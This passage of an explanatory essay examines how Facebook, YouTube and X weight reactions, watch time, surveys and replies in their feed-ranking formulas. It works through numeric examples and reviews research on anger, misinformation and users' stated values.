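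Integrity staff wanted bigger changes. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares it predicted they would get further down a chain of reshares, after early tests suggested that the change reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI is the company's abbreviation for the metric.

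### When anger went to zero

The published accounts disagree about how Facebook lowered the weights from five points. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of The Washington Post's report on the weights, says that Facebook cut anger alone to four points in 2018. Metz cites an internal note of 11 December 2019, written when all the reactions still had the same weight. The note is better evidence because it is dated and comes from inside the company. The accounts agree that anger's weight had fallen to 1.5 by some point in 2020.

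Metz's documents also show that the weight for anger went to zero in the autumn of 2020, a year before the press reported it. The final proposal is dated 31 July. The staff who wrote it had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. A staff post of 15 September announced the change for about 1 October. According to Techdirt, the new weight for both love and sad was 2 points. For love, that was a rise from 1.5 but still far below the original 5.

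After the change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Nieman Lab concludes that there was no trade-off. This account of the finding comes from a summary of a news report and includes no figures. Facebook also planned to change other weights at the same time and to stop counting deleted and single-character comments, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Still, the result is plausible because angry was the least used reaction, so removing its points would have left most posts ranked about where they were.

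### Objections to the story

The Washington Post's headline was "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". Techdirt fairly objects that a reader could easily conclude that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when love, haha, wow and sad were also worth five points.

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, also objects that people used love about 25 to 30 times as often as angry, so love had far more influence on which posts the feed promoted. That must be right across Facebook as a whole, but a rare reaction can still matter a great deal to one kind of post. Pew Research Center found that in July 2020, about three quarters of the reactions to American lawmakers' posts were likes, 8 per cent were loves and 6 per cent were angers. At the original weights, every 100 of these reactions would have included 40 points from love and 30 from anger. At Cato's ratio, anger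 would have added only about 1.5 points for the same 8 loves. Love overtook anger on the lawmakers' posts only in late 2018, so anger was more common for most of the new metric's first year.

Cato also defends the five-to-one ratio, arguing that the like is the default and other reactions take an extra step, so those rarer reactions are a stronger signal of interest. This is a good reason to give them more weight than a like if the goal is to measure how strongly people respond, but it doesn't show that people value what they responded to. If rarity alone set the weights, anger would also get more points than love, because it was the rarest reaction.

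### What an angry click means

Suppose the local paper posts a story headlined "City hid lead test results for two years", and three readers press angry. One thinks the story is false and is angry at the post. Another has hated the reporter for years and would press angry on anything she wrote. The third believes the story, is angry at the city, and is grateful to the paper for finding out.

The first two would probably like fewer posts of this kind, and the third would like more. A weight of five helps the third reader and annoys the others. A negative weight would do the reverse, and would also reduce the reach of the paper's report on a real injustice. With a weight of zero, the angry clicks of all three have no effect. No single weight can be right for everyone, because the button doesn't record what a reader is angry about.

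Friends can also use the angry reaction to express sympathy. When someone posts that her bicycle was stolen, an angry face means you are on her side, which is surely what Facebook meant by a meaningful interaction. But surveys also showed that users disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. Techdirt mentions another argument from inside the company, that anger is a core human emotion and can lead to protest movements against corrupt governments.

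According to The Hill, Zuckerberg gave the angry face another meaning when he encouraged users to press it on posts they didn't like. They didn't know that the formula would show them more posts like those. Other buttons were ambiguous too. In Myanmar, a "haha" on a serious post was an insult. The internal note of December 2019 included a Burmese cartoon in which a student has to wait a year for his education because he reacted with "haha" to all of someone's posts.

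As with Ines and Paul, other recorded behaviour could help software tell some of these readers apart. The reader who hates the reporter might hide her next article, and the one angry at the city might share the story with neighbours and look for the follow-up.

### What Meta has disclosed since

The weights from 2017 to 2020 are no longer current. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. That October, a spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company was trying to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with "a disproportionate amount of angry reactions".

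Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since published descriptions of how it ranks posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated on 24 June 2026, covers posts from people, pages and groups that a user follows. A lightweight model first selects about 500 posts, then other models predict the user's responses, and the system orders the posts by a combined relevance score. The inputs include "an embedding to represent the viewer", which helps predict whether the user will press a "Show more" button. Meta doesn't publish the weights it uses to combine the predictions.

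In an undated explanation, Meta says its feed uses more than 100 prediction models. One listed prediction is how likely a user is to interact with a post "by liking, reacting or commenting on it". This entry groups love and anger together again, but Meta also says it merged similar models into single descriptions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the current system predicts the two reactions separately, or what weight it gives either one.

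The same list includes predictions of whether users will hide a post and whether they will find it "worth your time". Meta learns about the second by surveying people. Their answers are stated preferences, which could help with the story about the lead tests, because a reader who is angry at the city can say the post was worth reading and one who thinks it is a lie can say it wasn't.

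## YouTube's search for a better measure than the click

YouTube has changed what it counts, whereas Facebook kept counting the same buttons and changed how many points each was worth. In 2008, when YouTube's engineers began work on a recommender, the site had one "Trending" page that showed everybody the most popular videos. YouTube later added personal recommendations, which it judged at first by clicks, then by viewing time, and then partly by what viewers said in surveys. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who spent more than a decade on the system, gave this history in 2021 in YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system*.

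### From clicks to viewing time

Goodrow argues against using clicks as the measure with the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The next two recommendations the fan clicks on are also videos of people talking. A system that counts clicks records all three as successes, though the fan still hasn't seen any tennis.

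In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. In its announcement, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube acknowledged that it had designed its search and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks whether or not anyone kept watching. The new system also counted the videos a person watched afterwards. Some creators had started making shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and YouTube warned them that this wouldn't help.

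Goodrow says views fell by 20 per cent straight away, while the time people spent watching rose immediately, according to the announcement. YouTube took the longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that it also gave its partners more chances to earn money.

By 2016 YouTube used two neural networks to recommend videos. The first picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and the second ranked them. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington and Adams (2016) describe the first network as a generalisation of matrix factorisation, which YouTube had used before. They trained it on the videos people finished because viewing records were far more plentiful than thumbs up, thumbs down and survey answers. They acknowledged the drawback of this choice: "We rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction".

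### The watch-time model, with five impressions

The second network used a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a user clicks on an impression, one showing of a video to one person. The model gives each impression a probability q, and the odds are q/(1 − q). A probability of 0.2, for example, means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

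Ordinary training counts every impression once. Covington and Adams weighted each clicked impression by the time the viewer spent watching and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1.

Suppose YouTube shows a documentary about the Moon landings to five people. One clicks and watches for 10 minutes, and four scroll past. If the model has no other information about these people, it has to find a single q for all five impressions that makes this loss as small as possible:

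loss = −10 × ln(q) − 4 × ln(1 − q)

The first term comes from the click, with its weight of 10, and the second from the four people who scrolled past. The minimum is where 10/q = 4/(1 − q), so q = 10/14, or about 0.71. This is obviously not the probability of a click, which was one in five. The useful number is the odds, which are 10/4 = 2.5. In general:

learned odds = total minutes watched ÷ number of impressions without a click

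YouTube wanted the expected watch time, the average minutes per impression, which here is 10/5 = 2. The odds divide by only the unclicked impressions, giving 10/4 = 2.5, which is 25 per cent too high. If one person in a thousand had clicked, the odds would be 10/999 and the average 10/1000, which are practically the same. The blogger srome tested this with 100,000 simulated impressions in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*. The learned odds were within about 0.1 per cent of the average watch time when about one impression in a thousand led to a click, but twice the average when half did. Covington and Adams say that clicks were rare enough on YouTube for the method to work.

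Two more videos in this example are also shown five times each. One has a misleading thumbnail that gets three clicks, but each viewer leaves after half a minute. The other is a second documentary, as watchable as the first, that claims the Moon landings were staged.

| Video | Clicks | Total minutes | Odds with equal weights | Odds with watch-time weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 3 | 1.5 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
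| True documentary | 1 | 10 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| False documentary | 1 | 10 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

Changing the weights solves the tennis fan's problem, since the video with the misleading thumbnail drops from first place to last. It doesn't separate the two documentaries, because the calculation uses only impressions, clicks and minutes watched. A false video that people watch for as long as a true one gets the same score.

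The real network had hundreds of inputs, so it would rarely give two videos the same score. The most informative inputs described what the user had done before with the same channel and with similar videos. The network could well learn to group hoaxes together, as matrix factorisation does with horror films, and using that group to identify the people who watch hoaxes longest would then lower the loss.

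### Asking the viewer

Goodrow admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. All of those hours count toward watch time. Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, described to the marketing news site PPC Land a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes.

A spokeswoman said that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to Fortune (2019). To measure satisfaction, YouTube asks people to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts the viewing time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. It also asks why they chose the rating, for instance whether the video was inspiring or meaningful. The company sends out millions of these surveys a month, Social Media Today reports, but most viewings have no rating. YouTube therefore trained another model on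 the answers to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

YouTube doesn't publish the formula that combines these predictions with watch time, but a simple version shows how they could change a ranking. Suppose a late-night viewer would probably watch 40 minutes of random clips, with a 20 per cent chance of rating them four or five stars. The same viewer would watch a cooking lesson for 12 minutes, with a 90 per cent chance of a high rating. The clips rank higher by watch time alone. Multiplying watch time by the chance of a high rating gives an expected valued watch time of 10.8 minutes for the lesson and 8 for the clips, which puts the lesson first.

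According to Search Engine Journal, Beaupré told creators that the aim was to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do. The survey partly achieves this for viewers who answer it. The newspaper columnist's fan and critic, for example, could now give different ratings. But if neither answers and their records are identical, the predictor still produces the same rating for both. YouTube's check with held-back answers can't reveal this kind of error, because it covers only people who respond.

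Star ratings don't measure truth either. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it.

### Raters and the "borderline" label

To deal with such videos, YouTube added a judgement from outside the viewing data. In 2019 it began to demote what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. Goodrow's examples include claims that the Moon landing was faked and that orange juice can cure cancer. YouTube had already used such judgements on a smaller scale, with classifiers that kept racy or violent videos out of recommendations from 2011 and a demotion of sensational tabloid material in 2015.

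Human evaluators in many countries first rate videos using published guidelines. To decide whether to label a video borderline, they consider whether it is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. They score its authoritativeness separately, based on the expertise the subject needs, the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and whether the video is meant as satire. Doctors and other certified experts help with specialised subjects. YouTube then trains a model to imitate the evaluators' decisions and applies it to every video on the site. It promotes news and information videos more if they have higher authoritativeness scores, and demotes borderline videos on any subject.

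The ranking model can keep predicting viewing time or satisfaction while the label overrides its result. YouTube doesn't publish how much it demotes a labelled video. If the demotion were 90%, the false documentary would fall from 2.5 to 0.25, below the misleading thumbnail, and the true documentary would stay at 2.5. Tubefilter (2021) quotes Goodrow as saying that satisfaction is the most important thing for the recommender "after responsibility".

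According to Goodrow, the change cut the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70 per cent. By 2021, he wrote, borderline viewing that came from recommendations was well below 1 per cent, and YouTube aimed to bring it under 0.5 per cent of all views. These figures come from the company and presumably rely on its own classifier to decide what is borderline, so they wouldn't include a hoax that the classifier misses. The 70 per cent figure also excludes viewing by subscribers, who are the people most likely to watch.

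The earlier demotion of tabloid videos raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. The ranking was built to maximise predicted viewing, yet it had been recommending videos that reduced viewing, perhaps because they put some people off coming back.

### Whether raters give the system access to truth

YouTube, which Google owns, was already using a better proxy for truth than the click when O'Neil said that Google had none. The newer measure is still a proxy, because the classifier predicts what a rater would say, and the rater can be wrong. Several of the questions raters answer are about reputation, so a careful amateur who is right could score lower than a respected channel repeating a mistake. Goodrow concedes that misinformation "often lacks a clear consensus" and can depend on a person's perspective, and gives this as a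 reason for leaving such videos up.

Clicks and ratings are both proxies, but a rating can reflect whether a video's claims are true even when viewers' behavior doesn't. If somebody re-edited the false documentary so that all its claims were true, and people watched it for just as long, its watch-time score would stay at 2.5, but a competent rater who checked the claims would change the label. The rating depends on the truth through evidence, as does most people's knowledge that astronauts reached the Moon. Few people have checked that for themselves, but we don't usually say they have no access to the fact.

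The classifier has less direct access to a video's meaning than the raters do, because it learns whatever features go with their labels. These may include a channel's history or style of presentation as well as the claims themselves. A new hoax presented like a serious documentary could get past the classifier until people rate similar videos. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, with video makers learning to look authoritative instead of to attract clicks.

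### The dispute over extreme videos

The best-known critic of watch time is Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013. He argued that people watch conspiracy videos for a long time, so a system that rewards viewing time promotes them, and their success encourages creators to make more. In *The Social Dilemma*, he says that the algorithm recommended flat-Earth videos hundreds of millions of times. He also wrote a program that ran a search and then followed YouTube's suggestions. The Guardian reported its results in 2018, and YouTube disputed the method and the conclusions. The program had no viewing history, so it couldn't show what YouTube recommended to people with established tastes.

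Goodrow replies that borderline videos aren't more engaging than others on average. Flat-Earth videos get far fewer views each than other videos do, and surveys show that they satisfy only a very small share of viewers. This may be true without refuting Chaslot, because a recommender ranks videos for one person at a time. Suppose that 1 in 100 people would watch a hoax for an hour and nobody else would click on it. The hoax would average 0.6 minutes per impression, less than the 0.8 minutes for a four-minute song that a fifth of people play to the end. But the one person in a hundred would watch the hoax for 60 minutes and the song for at most 4, so a model that can identify that person will recommend the hoax.

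Later evidence about how often this happened to real viewers mostly goes against a strong version of Chaslot's claim. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. People who watched such videos also tended to visit similar websites elsewhere, which suggests that they already had a taste for this content when they came to YouTube. The records showed which pages people opened but not what YouTube had recommended to them, so they are indirect evidence about the recommender.

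*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) draws on survey answers and browser data from 1,181 Americans in 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. A small group who had already scored high on racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for those channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

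That study began after YouTube started demoting borderline videos, and Chen and colleagues say this change may explain their findings. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against Chaslot's description of YouTube in 2020 than against his description of the years before 2019. They also don't show that the recommender is entirely blameless. Once somebody subscribes to an extremist channel, YouTube uses that recorded preference to recommend more of the channel's videos.

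### Recommenders that have already learned language

The watch-time network of 2016 identified a video mainly by an arbitrary number and learned about it from the people who watched it. Some of YouTube's current software starts from a language model instead. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, now in use across YouTube, that adapts Google's Gemini in three steps to recommend videos.

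The first step gives every video a "Semantic ID", a short sequence of code words that a language model can process like ordinary words. A separate network computes the code from the video's text, images and sound, and pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar codes. Because the code also depends on content, the two documentaries could get different codes even if exactly the same people watched both.

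Next, Gemini trains on about 260 billion more tokens. Half the examples are watch histories, including how long each person watched. The other half connect the codes with titles, descriptions and automatic captions. After this stage, the model can complete a sentence about a video given only its code.

Finally, engineers train the model to predict the code of the video a user clicked on next. The loss for one click is:

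loss = −r × (sum of the log-probabilities of the code words of the clicked video)

Here r is a reward that engineers design by hand, and a click with a higher r counts for more. In practice, He and colleagues use r to decide how often a click appears in the training data, which has much the same effect and takes less computation. The 2016 model did something similar, using minutes watched in place of r. He and colleagues say they select examples based on engagement and satisfaction, and they don't mention truth as a signal.

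To find out how much the knowledge of language helped, the researchers trained four versions of the model on a week of data and tested them on the next day's data. The score measures how often the video a person watched next was among the model's top ten predictions.

| Starting point | Without the extra training on histories and descriptions | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.19 | 0.27 |
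| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from Gemini improved the results in both columns, but by only 0.01 after the extra training. That small gain probably understates the value of language, because the version that started from random settings also learned from titles and captions. He and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from either Gemini's understanding of language or a general skill with sequences, without settling which. This evidence doesn't show that PLUM recommends better because it understands what videos mean.

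The comparison with YouTube's older system is also mixed. For long videos, people clicked on PLUM's suggestions 1.42 times as often but watched each for 0.72 times as long, so the viewing time per impression was about the same (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). For Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, both numbers were higher with PLUM. When YouTube added PLUM's candidates to the pool in a live test, its satisfaction measure rose by 0.06 per cent for long videos and 0.39 per cent for Shorts. Snapchat has since launched a similar system, which raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent in a live test, according to *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026).

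PLUM picks candidates, and other models still decide their final order. An outside study, *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), suggests that similarity of meaning has little influence on that order. It compared the video a person later watched with another from the same list whose content matched the person's history almost equally well. YouTube's ranking favoured the watched video but placed the other no better than chance. The study attributes the difference to other signals, which may include YouTube's earlier placement of the video.

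Whether a language model represents truth at all is a separate question. If Gemini has information that separates the true documentary from the false one, PLUM's final training rewards using it only where it helps predict a click. For example, a person who seeks out hoaxes is more likely to click on the false documentary, so the model could use that information to recommend it.

Google has also used language models to help choose the measure itself. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes Gemini agents that propose changes to YouTube's ranking software, test them on past data and run live experiments with the best ones. One agent rewrites the reward that the ranker learns to predict. It searches the logs for patterns, such as whether people spend longer watching the videos they share, and chooses from about a hundred signals, including survey answers and whether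 people return.

Wang and colleagues judge a new reward by checking whether the ranker's predictions of it correlate with some other desirable behaviour, such as long viewing, and then wait days or weeks for the results of a live test. The agent can't judge the reward by how well the ranker learns to predict it, because an easy target like clicks would always score best. They acknowledge that recommenders have no "clear oracle for user satisfaction", and that a badly chosen reward can improve the test score while making users less satisfied.

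The agent's most successful new reward multiplied the old formula by a factor for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. It outperformed the reward engineers had designed by hand and raised the company's main metric, which the paper doesn't name, by 0.05 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as long-term satisfaction, but they tell the agent to find signals that are "highly predictive of user engagement".

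## How X's feed treats an angry reply

A reply on X, formerly Twitter, often shows why the person wrote it. A human reader can easily tell whether it thanks the author, corrects a figure or calls the author a liar. X's ranking formula has one entry for all three, the probability that the user will reply. Facebook similarly once gave its love and angry buttons equal points, but a reply, unlike a button press, can also say what the person is angry about.

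### What the formula counts

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to publish the feed's code and update it every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January, according to PPC Land. In its description of the May release, X (2026) explains that the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the site. A network adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post.

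Eleven of the actions are ordinary engagement, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post or following its author. The other four are marking the post as not interesting, blocking or muting the author, and reporting the post. The program then calculates:

score = sum over the fifteen actions of (weight × predicted probability)

Actions such as liking have positive weights and actions such as blocking have negative ones, but the May description doesn't give their sizes. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

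Suppose the critic of the bicycle columnist uses X. He has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. He will never like the columnist's latest post, but he has a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.1 + 0.001 × 27 = 0.127 and the columnist's post scores 0.01 × 27 = 0.27, so the feed puts the columnist's post first.

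The network may well distinguish the critic from a fan who also replies. The fan's history contains likes for the columnist, while the critic's contains none and perhaps a week-long mute. The network would then predict a lower chance of a like and a higher chance of a block for the critic. But the formula adds each prediction separately, so a probable reply earns the same points whether or not a like is expected with it. The critic's hostility can lower the columnist's score only through the lower chance of a like and the penalties for a possible block or mute.

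### An audit of the engagement ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what such a ranking adds to a feed. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order. For each one, they judged what its author felt, reported their own feelings, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar posts.

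The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the engagement ranking and the latest posts. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings of the latest posts were spread.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average post in the engagement ranking angrier than about 68 per cent of the latest posts. The ranked posts were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the posts the ranking chose, readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents and slightly better, by 0.08, about their own side.

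Some people follow angry accounts, but that alone doesn't explain the extra anger, because the latest posts came from the same accounts. The last row of the table shows that users wanted the political posts chosen by the ranking less than the latest ones. For politics, this is evidence against the idea that users want the angriest posts from the people they follow and have no other way to ask for them. For posts in general, users slightly preferred the ranking's choices. Experiments inside Twitter had also found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the latest posts.

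The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall. They also had to rate every post, when normally they could have scrolled past. The direction of the results doesn't depend entirely on their judgement of other people's emotions, because OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave similar ratings from the text alone.

### Ranking by what people say they want

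Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. A post scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement ranking.

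A feed that follows stated preferences can show people more of what they already agree with. The small pool of posts may partly explain this, since the engagement ranking had chosen about half of them and polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. The researchers also tried breaking ties by whether a post expressed hostility towards the reader's opponents. Many posts tie because there are only three possible answers, so this rule can make a large difference. The rule greatly reduced hostile posts without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

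### Whose values the feed promotes

Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with what users say matters to them. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and asked them about the 19 values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include caring, tradition, security and the preservation of nature. A browser extension recorded each person's Following feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow, and their For You feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in For You.

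They compared the results with each user's own values by rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Suppose someone ranks five values in the order caring, nature, tolerance, tradition and security, and the feed ranks them 2, 5, 4, 1 and 3. The differences in rank are 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2, and their squares add up to 24. For five values, the correlation is 1 − 24/20 = −0.2. The two rankings disagree weakly, since the feed puts tradition first and nature last but still ranks caring second.

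| What the researchers compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the For You feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

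The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The posts that the feed promoted from those accounts had an average correlation of −0.150 with their values. The feed most strongly promoted tradition, security and obedience to rules, and it demoted caring and concern for nature. The second study also found a negative correlation for Democrats. The correlation for Republicans was close to zero in both studies and changed sign, so the feed's choices probably had little connection with Republicans' values.

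Likes and reposts matched users' values much better than replies did, and replies were only 6.8 per cent of the engagement the paper recorded. The paper therefore doesn't support the general claim that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which appears in Stanford HAI's announcement of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

### How a loop could form

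Replies may still matter a great deal because of their weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies create a feedback loop, which the critic's numbers can illustrate.

The columnist's post starts with a score of 0.27, above the photo's 0.127, so the critic sees it first and writes an angry reply. X adds the reply to his history, which probably raises the network's estimate of the chance that he will reply again. If that estimate rises from 1 to 2 per cent for the next column, the column's score doubles to 0.54, which moves it from third in his feed to first. He sees more columns, so he has more chances to reply, and each reply strengthens the prediction. His friends' posts move down the page, which gives him fewer chances to like them. X also uses his history to find posts from accounts he doesn't follow, so posts from other campaigners for bicycle lanes may start to appear.

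Epstein and colleagues think Democrats may be more exposed to the loop because the most popular posts on X mostly express values that Republicans hold, which would give Democrats more posts to argue with. But the gap between the parties could also arise without the loop. If the feed promotes tradition and security to everyone, people who care less about those values will have a lower correlation even if they never reply to anything.

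The researchers observed the feeds without changing anything, so the study can show which values the feed promoted during those weeks and how well they matched users' own, but not that replying caused the mismatch. They recorded engagement during the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so these replies can't have influenced those feeds and can only indicate people's earlier habits. The engagement data are also sparse, covering 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of those actions, or about 65, split between the two parties.

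X could test the loop directly by leaving replies out of the score for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' feeds a month later. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead tested how the feed affects political opinions. According to Nature Asia (2026), they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or the latest posts for about seven weeks in 2023. People assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithm to the latest posts had little effect on their views. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the algorithm can change opinions, but the experiment doesn't show what part replies played.

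### X's response

X didn't answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) and that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". As a former insider, he confirmed the step that the study couldn't test.

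Bier said that X had changed this in July 2026 by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends, and that ragebait had fallen roughly tenfold. He gave no data. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* reports that he had also admitted that month that the algorithm was "missing" data about people who follow each other.

In the critic's feed, the change would raise the photo's score to 0.1 + 0.001 × 27 × 15 = 0.505, moving it above the columnist's post, which would stay at 0.27. The change promotes friends' posts but doesn't alter the points for an angry reply to a stranger. If the critic and his uncle follow each other and quarrel about politics every week, the uncle's posts would also get the boost.

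More recent numbers come from Peter Mick's unofficial readings of X's code releases, which he does with the help of Claude. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives a weight of 0.708 for a like and 20 for a reply between people who follow each other, or about 28 likes. A predicted "not interested" counts for −55.72, enough to cancel nearly 79 likes, and this penalty has grown since August. X has also added labels for posts that push people to reply, and says a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was already in force, because one switch isn't in the public code. The rules he describes depend on who is replying to whom and on what the post pushes people to do, not on whether the reply is angry or grateful.

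### Estimating value from one trusted signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) proposes a way to set the weights without guessing. It treats whether a user values an item as a hidden fact, and calculates the probability that they do, given everything the user did. Connecting behaviour with value requires assuming what at least one action means. The paper uses Twitter's "See less often" button and assumes that nobody presses it on something they value.

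The following invented numbers show how one button can help to interpret the others. Suppose users press it on 1 per cent of all items, and the designers assume that users value half of the items. All the presses must then fall on the other half, where the rate is 2 per cent. If the button's rate depends only on value, then for any other action:

probability of no value = rate of "See less often" after that action ÷ 2 per cent

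If people press the button on 0.2 per cent of the items they reply to, the probability that such an item has no value is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so 90 per cent of these items have value.

This simple version fails when people need to look at an item before rejecting it. Suppose they press the button on 2.5 per cent of the items they click. The formula gives 2.5/2 = 1.25, and a probability can't be greater than 1. Milli, Belli and Hardt found this problem when they used data from Twitter's notifications, which recommend posts to users. Their simplest model gave impossible results for almost every action.

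They corrected it by letting the rate of button presses depend on whether the user had already clicked or opened the notification. To do this, they had to estimate how often people click on things they don't value. They compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is rough.

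The corrected model put the probability of value at 65 per cent for a click, 77 per cent for watching a video and 93 per cent for a reply. It could also interpret actions in combination, which a weighted sum can't do. A long session was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the app through the notification (91 per cent), but weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (64 per cent), since the session might have had nothing to do with the notification.

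The figure for replies is surprising, because the paper's first example of engagement without value is someone who replies in anger. Angry replies to these notifications may have been rare, or people who reply in anger may seldom press "See less often". The critic enjoys having the last word and doesn't want to stop seeing the columnist, so the model would count his replies as signs of value. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "value" should mean, which the designers decided when they chose the button. Their choice is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires assumptions of this kind.

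Milli, Belli and Hardt checked whether the relationships between actions looked reasonable, but they didn't compare the estimates with users' survey answers. They recommend that comparison as a further test. They also urge platforms to give people better ways to respond than a click.

### Letting users set the values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ask users directly. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses Schwartz's values, and users choose how much weight each value gets. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

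score = sum over the values of (user's weight × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose the critic gives caring a weight of 1 and everything else 0. A neighbour's offer to drive people to hospital might score 3 for caring, and the columnist's joke about drivers might score 1. The neighbour's post then ranks first, no matter how likely the critic is to reply to the joke. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

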